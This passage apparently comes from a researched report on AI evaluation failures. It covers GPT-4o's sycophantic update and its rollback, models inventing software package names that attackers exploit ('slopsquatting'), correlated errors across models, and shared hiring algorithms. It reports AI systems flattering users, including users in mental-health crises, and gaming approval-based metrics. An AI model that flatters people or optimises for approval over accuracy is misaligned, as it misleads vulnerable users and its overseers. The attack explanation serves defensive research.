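When users made invalid moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, but −2.3 points in a dataset designed to study diverse values, with annotators from five countries. The paper suggests that the setting matters, because people voting for a favourite reply may judge differently from people asked to think about values. So an approval score can be a fair guide in most conversations but mislead in those where someone needs correcting.

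The misleading metric explains more of the failure than the missing test does. OpenAI used user approval both as a training reward and as evidence for the launch, so the A/B tests were not an independent check. At Meta, a model that predicted love reactions also predicted the results of ten earlier live tests, with a correlation of 0.95. A company that trains a model on approval should therefore expect it to do well in tests that measure approval.

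OpenAI might have launched the update even with a sycophancy score. It had tests for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block releases. To make a difference, a sycophancy test would have needed a threshold that the update had to meet, however much users liked it.

The average may still have been accurate for most conversations. Lambert asks whether the update was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, OpenAI could have kept the gains and fixed the rest, but it needed separate results for personal advice to know that.

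### Severe harm to a few users

The most serious consequences affected few users, and a small test could easily have missed them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who were hospitalized and three who died. The April update can't account for all the cases, because ChatGPT's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails about extraordinary conversations in March, and other sycophantic versions were in use before and after the update.

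OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these signs. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and their thumbs-up clicks would look like everyone else's. Testers could have detected the flattery with far less data than they would have needed to detect this kind of harm.

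### What the rollback repaired

The rollback supports the argument that a shared fault is easier to repair. OpenAI withdrew the update from all its users in about a day, far faster than Waymo fixed its school bus fault.

But the replacement, a March version that staff called GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of users.

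OpenAI also changed its release process. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to spot checks, let volunteers try some updates early and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that by September 2026 OpenAI required a new model to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model respects limits on its behaviour, before staff could use it widely. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI has begun to simulate deployment before release.

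### Sycophancy since the rollback

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The result from real traffic is stronger evidence, because a model can learn to do well on a score used in its training without improving as much elsewhere.

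OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after paying customers said they preferred its warmth. The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT for February 2026, reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

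Newer models can also look less sycophantic than they are. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) had 106 models answer only yes or no to questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, with each question asked neutrally and with "right?" at the end. Adding "right?" made the old GPT-3.5 Turbo agree 4 percentage points more often and the recent GPT-6.1 Sol agree 28 points less often.

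But when users said they had already settled on an option, 105 of the 106 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often after a settled choice. A developer that tested only the first wording would think it had fixed the problem. The choices had no wrong answers, so the experiment measures sensitivity to wording rather than harmful advice.

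Memory can make sycophancy worse, as OpenAI noticed in some cases in 2025. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A test that starts every conversation without stored information would miss this increase.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which documents the August 2026 update to ChatGPT's default models, covers emotional reliance and mental health but has no section on sycophancy. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the previous default. OpenAI released the model after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies. Those experiments are better evidence than the A/B tests of April 2025 because they counted bad replies rather than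 thumbs-up clicks. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of ChatGPT's traffic, so this time the sample size matters.

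## Invented software package names that several models repeat

Programmers usually rely on packages, software that other people have published in public registries such as PyPI (for Python code) and npm (for JavaScript). AI models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, an error researchers call package hallucination. It is much easier to count than the flattery in GPT-4o, because a program can look up every recommended name in the registry. The usual score is the share of recommended packages that don't exist.

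Most invented names do little harm because the installation fails and the programmer looks for the right package. But anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a new user's first upload. An attacker can therefore publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent, and programmers who trust the recommendation will install it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack slopsquatting in April 2025. The word combines "AI slop" with typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspelled versions of popular package names.

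An attacker who publishes a malicious package under an invented name can succeed only if a model recommends that name again. Suppose models A and B each recommend 25,000 packages, of which 1,000 don't exist, so both invent packages 4% of the time. Model A invents 1,000 different names, while model B invents ten names and recommends each 100 times. With ten malicious packages, an attacker could match ten of model A's invented recommendations or all 1,000 of model B's.

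### Rerunning the same prompt

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of invented package names. The researchers gave 16 models questions from the programming website Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models recommended nonexistent packages 440,445 times, using 205,474 different names, so each name appeared about twice on average.

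That average doesn't show whether a few names keep returning. The researchers therefore reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each, using four of the models and only Python. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, between one and nine times in 18%, and never in 39%.

The average name therefore reappeared in roughly half of the reruns (46% to 57%, depending on how the 18% were spread), but few names had an elicitation probability near 50%. If every name had a 50% chance of reappearing in each rerun, only about one in 1,000 would have appeared in all ten.

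The test overrepresents persistent names, because a prompt qualified only if it had already produced an invented name once. It is certain to include a name that a model gives every time, but will usually miss one that the model gives once in 100 tries. Persistent names therefore probably make up less than 43% of all the names a model might invent. But users are also more likely to encounter the names that a model repeats often, so the figure is a fair guide to what they see.

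Making a model's word choice less random doesn't solve the problem. Spracklen and colleagues point out that a persistent invented name is often the model's most likely answer, so a model that always picks the most likely words would still produce it.

### Rates in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same set of prompts to five more recent models from four companies in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same rate as for the best commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer much worse than the others. The companies have since released newer models, which these rates do not cover.

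The figures come from the fourth version of the study, published in November 2026. Churilov first compared the names with old lists of packages, which gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. For the new version he checked every name against the live registries and asked whether the package had existed when the model named it. The rates fell by about a fifth, mainly because the name a Python program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it, so some correct code had looked like an invention. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, describe a related mistake. Modules that come with Python appear in no registry, and counting them as inventions can raise the measured rate by up to 9.4 percentage points.

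The rate also depends heavily on what the models are asked. Churilov's five models invented about 5% of packages in tasks based on package descriptions, but only 2% to 3% in answers to Stack Overflow questions. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found no invented packages in 1,134 pieces of code that six models wrote for realistic tasks with mostly well-known libraries. When the prompts asked for obscure or made-up libraries, 244 of 600 pieces of code contained one. They conclude that "slopsquatting is a tail-risk problem, not a mean-case one".

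The researchers found no failures in 1,134 tests, but this is weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests, because they used only 189 prompts, each with six models, and models can fail on the same prompts. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% if all the tests are independent, but 1.6% if only the prompts are.

### How the denominator changes the ranking

Churilov reports the invented names as a share of all package mentions and of all responses. The last column below leaves out refusals, which he defines as responses in which the model declined or gave no usable code.

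| Model | Refusals | Package mentions that are invented | Responses with an invented package | Same, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented package names per mention and the lowest per response. It refused almost a third of the prompts, and these refusals lower its per-response rate because they count as responses but contain no packages. It ranks third on the prompts it answered. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have caused some of the refusals.

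Sonnet also had a lower rate of invented names per mention than DeepSeek, but its answers were more likely to contain one because it named about 1.06 packages per answered prompt and DeepSeek named only 0.67.

GPT-5.4-mini's lead over Haiku per response is not statistically significant, nor are the differences per mention between the three worst models. Still, a company could choose a different model depending on which column it saw. The rate per response suits a company that wants to know how often its programmers will run into a failed installation. It would also need to look at refusals, because a programmer who gets no code is not much better off. None of the columns shows whether a model keeps inventing the same names.

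### Names that all five models invent

Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in his data but 42% of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). On average, each appeared about 26 times, while the other names appeared fewer than two times. Because he took only one response per prompt, most of these repeats must have come from different questions, so a programmer doesn't have to type a particular prompt to encounter one of these names.

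In 2024, 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. Churilov's figures are not directly comparable, since he tested fewer and more similar models. Each pair of his models shared an average of 22% of the names that either model invented. The highest overlap was 34%, between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini.

A malicious package published under one of the 104 names could reach customers of all four companies. Switching models would not protect them, and neither would a limit on the rate of invented names. A buyer that rejected every model with more than 5% invented mentions would exclude GPT-5.4-mini but accept the other four, which recommend the same 104 names.

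Churilov suggests two reasons why several models invent the same names. The first is that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and all the companies train their models on similar public text. The second is that models extend naming habits to packages that don't follow them. Both causes lie outside any one company, so a company that retrains its model removes the names only for its own customers.

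Attackers cannot register some of the shared names, because PyPI forbids them or because they belong to an npm namespace that an organisation controls. PyPI's security team and the security company Socket reviewed Churilov's earlier, longer list of 139 names and found that outsiders could register 53 of them. Churilov has not repeated that estimate for the corrected list.

Shared errors also weaken backup systems. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a coding assistant that passed a task to a stronger model when the first model kept recommending suspicious packages. Both models belonged to Meta's Llama family, and the stronger one failed on about 84% of the 85 tasks it took over. These tasks were already difficult, and the experiment didn't include a backup from another family, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from using two models from the same family.

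### Evidence of actual harm

Only 25 (about 1%) of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data were registered as packages within roughly six months. One package carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the names to keep attackers out.

In April 2026, one day after sending his list of shared names to PyPI and Socket, he published it by mistake, and it stayed public until November. In that time, one of the 104 names in the corrected set was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 names that were not on the list. In a closer comparison, limited to names that four of the five models invent, none of the 87 published names was registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones.

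Publication thus had no detectable effect, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect a rise from 1% to anything below about 10.5%. Churilov also knows of only 20 downloads of the archived list and one public copy, so few attackers may have seen it.

More worrying, at least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. The malware may have had nothing to do with AI, since attackers were imitating package names long before programmers used chatbots. The models still recommend these names after the registries have removed the packages. Thirteen of the names are on npm, which replaces a removed malicious package with an empty placeholder of the same name. A placeholder counts as an existing package, so these 13 names don't raise the hallucination rate.

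Other cases show that invented names reach real software:

- The security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package in early 2024 under a name that models kept inventing. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that it had 30,000 downloads in three months.
- Alibaba copied the same invented installation command into the documentation of one of its projects, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*.
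- Another invented name spread to 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub through AI-written instructions for coding agents, as Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) describes. A researcher registered the name to protect users, and downloads followed.

Download counts include automated tools, so they don't show how many people followed a model's advice. The closest case to a large attack is PhantomRaven, a campaign of malicious packages that the company Koi Security exposed in October 2025. Root.cz reports that Koi Security linked the package names to slopsquatting. None of these cases includes a victim count, so the harm to date could be small. The 1% registration figure doesn't settle whether it is, because it counts a name that one model invented once the same as a name that five models repeat.

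### What an evaluation could report

An evaluator could publish the share of invented package names that reappear when the same prompt is run ten times, as Spracklen and colleagues did in 2024. Churilov's study did not test this. Rerunning the prompts behind his roughly 5,300 responses that contained an invented package, ten times each, would have required about 53,000 more responses, a quarter of the number he collected. Rewording the prompts would show whether a name depends on one phrasing.

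Churilov recommends that studies routinely report the invented names that several models share. A developer testing one model can't see this overlap and has little reason to look for it, because its own rate of invented names is the same whether or not competitors' models invent the same ones. The number of shared names that outsiders can still register would be even more useful, but only the registries can supply it.

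Publishing the names themselves would help attackers, so studies can report these measures as totals and give the lists to the registries.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to look up each recommended name before installing it, but this catches only names that nobody has registered, which are harmless. A package that an attacker has already published passes the check. Raj and Sahu found that half of the 179 recommendations their tool flagged referred to packages that were on PyPI. The tool flagged these for signs such as few maintainers or no link to source code, which are suspicious but don't prove malice.

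Hillah and colleagues added a similar check of a package's age and author to a detector. The check raised ten more warnings, all about two recently published packages. These counted as false alarms because the packages exist, so the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines false alarms and misses, fell from 0.917 to 0.898. The two packages may well be legitimate, but a malicious package would have lowered the score in the same way. A developer who chose the detector with the better score would therefore have dropped the only part that could detect an attack.

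*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stops a model from writing a package name in an installation command unless the name is on an approved list. This reduced invented names to zero on five models and added at most 0.3 seconds per response. If the list is just a fresh copy of the registry, it will include whatever attackers have uploaded, so a company would need a list of vetted packages. The method also doesn't constrain the rest of the code, and a model that can't finish an invented name may recommend a real package that does something else.

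Developers can also add the names of relevant real packages to the prompt. When Djire and colleagues did this with eight small models, the average rate of invented names across four programming languages fell from 29.7% to 18.1%, but in JavaScript it rose for seven of the eight models. Another method, which uses a second model when the main one has low confidence, lowered the Python rate from 24.7% to 21.3% but produced 78% fewer recommendations. To account for this drop, the researchers also scored how many of the recommended packages suited the task, giving an empty answer zero.

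Retraining can also weaken a model's coding ability. In the 2024 study, it cut one model's rate of invented package names from 16.1% to 2.7% but halved its score on a standard coding test. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique that trains a model on its own invented names. It reduced the rate by 88% without lowering the model's coding scores.

Registries can protect the users of every model. If PyPI and npm blocked the 104 shared names, up to 42% of the invented recommendations in Churilov's data would lead to an error message instead of a possible attack. The block would also protect users of older models, including those that companies run on their own computers and never update. The other 58% of recommendations are spread over more than 2,000 names, which are too many and too changeable to block one by one, but each name is much less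 useful to an attacker.

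## Models that make the same errors, and what this does to job applicants

An attacker who registers one of the 104 package names that five models all invent can reach customers of four companies at once. Package names may be an unusual case, because every model learns them from much the same tutorials. But if models also make the same errors on other subjects, a company that uses a second model to check the first gets less protection than it expects. And if one employer's software misjudges a job applicant, the next employer's software may make the same mistake.

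### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors among more than 350 language models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards. These contained answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford University's HELM.

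Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so two models picking among them at random would agree 33% of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which puts the chance rate at about 13%, but the average pair agreed 42% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. A Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

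The researchers then estimated which traits of a pair go with more agreement. On HELM, the predicted agreement for two models from different companies is

0.602 + 0.055 z₁ + 0.054 z₂ + 0.026 z₁z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are the models' accuracies, measured in standard deviations above the average. Two models of average accuracy thus agree on 60% of the questions that both miss, and two models one standard deviation better agree on about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. A buyer who picked two strong models from rival companies would therefore get more overlap than one who picked two average models from a single company. On Hugging Face the same gain in accuracy adds 5 points, while a shared company adds 7 and a shared underlying architecture 8.

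Shared errors also distort evaluations. Developers often have one model grade another's answers, and a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that each grader they tried overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

### Hard questions or shared faults

Models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard for all of them. Suppose every model answers 80% of a test's questions correctly and fails the same 20% because they are too hard. A baseline that uses only the models' accuracy predicts that any two of them will both fail on 4% of questions (0.2 × 0.2), so the actual 20% would look like strong evidence of a shared fault. A baseline that also accounts for each question's difficulty predicts the full 20%.

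Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline of this kind. (Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the earlier paper.) They borrowed it from educational testing, where the chance that respondent j answers question i correctly is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the respondent's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong respondents from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. When the researchers gave every question the same difficulty, the models' errors looked at least as correlated as in earlier work. When they let difficulty vary, much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

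This doesn't show that the models err independently, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. A question counts as hard if many models miss it. If they all miss it because they learned from the same faulty text, the analysis attributes the shared error to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues ran their analysis on HELM's OpenAI models alone, those models seemed barely correlated. The correlation among them emerged as the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any set of answers look independent.

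They still conclude that some monoculture exists on Hugging Face, because the models cluster by developer and model family rather than by overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. They reach no conclusion about HELM, where the models may err independently once difficulty is taken into account, or may be too alike for the method to detect what they share.

A poor baseline can also exaggerate the overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no events, found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, and concluded that the three models work as a single oracle with noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked random probabilities between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75, because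 the outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random forecast only 1/12. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of a shared bias.

Tieman and Markou provide better evidence from tests of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how popular each wrong answer is among models in general. On average, pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than this baseline predicts. Hard questions could explain part of the excess, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate.

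Tieman and Markou also found that some pairs of models overlap much less than others. They measured how alike two models write by compressing their responses together, since a file compressor saves more space when two texts share patterns. Agreement was 0.167 for the group of most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different fifth, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A company could use a test like this to choose a backup model.

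The right baseline depends on the decision. An evaluator who wants to know whether shared training data caused an error has to separate the effect of that data from the difficulty of the task. A company that wants to know whether a second model will catch the first one's mistakes only needs to know how often both fail on the same case, whatever the reason.

### Separately written programs that fail together

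Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In multi-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on 0.1% of inputs, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. A total of 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Of these programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times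 the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Supporters of multi-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

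Programs can fail together even when their authors have nothing in common. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains this with a formula in the tradition of the reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee. Let b(x) and t(x) be the chances that two programs fail on input x. The chance that both fail on a random input is

E[b(x)] E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x)),

where E is the average over inputs and the covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both programs. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a random half of those, and neither fails on anything else. Each program then has a failure rate of 0.5%, and independence predicts that both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. The true figure is 0.25%, a hundred times higher.

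*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test code by themselves. Using five agent tools between them, 23 models each wrote a program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, but two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected by chance.

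Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains the triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent tools.

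Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419.

A single shared mistake would account almost exactly for the failures that remain after voting. If 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three contain at least two of those programs and fail 419 times each. That averages 130.96 failures across all groups, and the researchers measured 130.99. Voting thus removed nearly all the mistakes unique to one program but left the shared one.

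In a broader test, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made much less difference than changing the model.

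Nogueira and colleagues' stronger models had more distinctive failures than their weaker ones, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs fail the same tests, while Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had failed. Strong models may share fewer failures and still choose the same wrong answer on the few questions both get wrong, perhaps because those questions have an especially tempting wrong option.

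### Pairs of agents with the same or different models

Companies increasingly have one AI agent check or continue another's work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested such pairs on 18,000 tasks, using fixed rules rather than another model to judge whether each agent had failed. The first agent passed its work to a second, which ran the same model, a different model from the same vendor, or a model from another vendor.

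| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if either does | Expected if independent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 90% | 24% | about 780 |
| Different model, same vendor | 39% | 51% | 74% | 28% | about 130 |
| Different vendor | 38% | 37% | 79% | 23% | about 110 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. Independent agents have an odds ratio of 1.

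When both agents used the same model, the second succeeded in only about 8% of the tasks that the first had failed. Using a different model reduced the overlap, but most of it remained. Changing the vendor as well brought no clear further gain. The 74% for the same vendor looks better than the 79% for another vendor because the second agent in that test used a weaker model, which often failed alone. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two in the odds ratio, which corrects for this.

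Some of the overlap could come from the handover, since bad work from the first agent makes the second one's task harder. So the researchers also tested agents working separately on the same task, and two copies of one model still failed together far more often than two different models. The main tests used small models, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest systems. The researchers were also testing their own framework, which is another reason to treat the figures with caution.

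### Twenty employers and the same CVs

Job applicants are more likely to get at least one interview when employers' rankings are unrelated. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which every employer ranks the same applicants and interviews its top quarter. If the rankings are unrelated, the probability that an applicant gets no interview from any of n employers is 0.75ⁿ, or 0.3% for 20 employers. When each of 20 employers instead used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Five or six employers with unrelated rankings would leave about the same share without one. If all the employers used one model, the figure would be 75%, because every employer would interview the same quarter.

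The 20% probably overstates the harm, because it is compared with unrelated rankings, which ignore qualifications. All the employers in the simulation had the same vacancy, so competent recruiters would agree that some applicants don't fit it. A fairer comparison would have 20 human recruiters rank the same CVs separately.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, named this pattern outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it as

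H = (share of people whom all decision-makers fail) ÷ (product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates).

If two employers each reject half of all applicants, H is 1 when their choices are independent, 2 when they reject the same half, and 0 when each accepts everyone the other rejects. In the simulation with 20 employers, each employer rejects 75% of applicants, and H is about 63 with randomly chosen models and about 240 with a single shared model.

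In the 2022 experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model, and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it.

### Rejections at 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, the vendor trained a model on the games of at least 50 current employees and used it to decide whether to recommend each applicant. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which usually meant that no person considered them further.

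Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If every position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten. This comparison is crude because some positions are more selective than others, but the researchers' own analysis also found that more people were rejected for every position they applied for than chance predicts. One cause is that the vendor used 42 of its models at more than one company, so a rejection by one of those companies guaranteed a rejection by the others that used the same model.

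For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was very close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently.

The vendor's models always give the same result for the same game scores, so the researchers could also calculate what would have happened if every applicant had applied for every position. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. But most people in the data applied only once. In the researchers' simulation, applicants would each have to send 25 applications for fewer than 0.1% of them to be rejected everywhere, whereas ten would be enough if decisions were independent.

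The records also show that an average can hide a problem in particular jobs. US guidelines treat a selection method as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's and the gap is statistically significant. Over all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. An earlier analysis by the vendor's researchers had reported only pooled results like these. When each position was tested separately, 10.6% failed for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

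These models date from before employers widely used language models, and the study doesn't measure whether a rejected person would have done the job well. But *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found similar patterns in other deployed systems across several settings, and improvements to individual models mostly did not reduce them.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

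Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without work than different algorithms would. Suppose two firms have one job each and three people apply. If both firms rank them Ana, Ben, Cara, the first firm hires Ana, the second hires Ben, and Cara goes without. If the second firm prefers Cara to Ben, Ben goes without instead, but the number of people without a job is the same. An employer whose first choice has taken another job moves down the list, so an applicant rejected by one firm isn't necessarily rejected by all.

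Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg made the same point in 2024, and also predicted that applicants as a group would benefit from a shared algorithm, because the applicants it ranks highest can choose among offers from many firms. Kim, Peng, Garg and colleagues tested this in a second simulation with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. Applicants who found work got jobs they preferred more when all the firms used one model than when the firms' rankings were unrelated.

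A shared model also reduced the advantage of having time to apply widely. When firms' rankings were unrelated, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. Among the simulations with language models, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, because they missed more of the best-qualified people. They did best with the newest models from five companies, even though these models' errors overlap more than those of models picked at random.

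The argument about numbers is sound for jobs, but it applies less well to decisions without a fixed number of places. A lender can approve everyone whose score is high enough, and a clinic can treat every patient whose illness its software detects. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm shuts out more people if each firm hires anyone above a fixed score, but they consider this hiring rule unrealistic because it assumes that more algorithms create more vacancies. A similar assumption is reasonable for loans and diagnoses, so a fault in a shared model can leave more people without credit or treatment.

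A shared algorithm can change how long the same person goes without work, even when the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs every year, so unemployment is always 10%. If every firm uses the same unchanging ranking, the same ten people are out of work each year. If the rankings are unrelated and change each year, the chance that a given person goes without work five years in a row is one in 100,000. Real markets lie between these extremes, because people gain skills and vendors update their models.

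Hedden and Raghavan also accept that using several different algorithms provides better information than using one, since their separate mistakes can partly cancel out. A single algorithm that combined them all could do at least as well, but it is unclear whether competing firms could build one.

### Finding the people whom every system rejects

An audit of one employer can't show whether the people it rejects are also rejected everywhere else. A vendor can find out by running its past applicants through all its models, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues did, and could publish H next to its average selection rates. Comparing vendors is harder, because a regulator or researcher would have to submit the same applicants to several vendors' systems. The data already exist for general language models, since leaderboards give many models the same questions. Kim and colleagues recommend that leaderboards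 regularly report how much the models' errors overlap.

Employers can also reduce total rejection without changing models. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on several of these studies, suggests that firms add some randomness to their decisions. Suppose 20 employers use the same model and each also interviews a random 5% of the people it rejects. An applicant the model rejects then has a 64% chance of at least one interview, and the share of applicants who get none falls from 75% to 27%. Each employer would hold about 15% more interviews, and some of them would go to unsuitable applicants.

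## How choosing by score can let shared faults through

The employers in those simulations used whichever model the researchers gave them, but real employers choose their software, as do hospitals, banks and taxi companies. Developers usually build many versions of a system and choose one to release. Scores guide most of these choices. Choosing by average score does little to remove a rare fault, and it can favour the fault if whatever causes it also raises the score.

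### Why a clean test removes so few faulty systems

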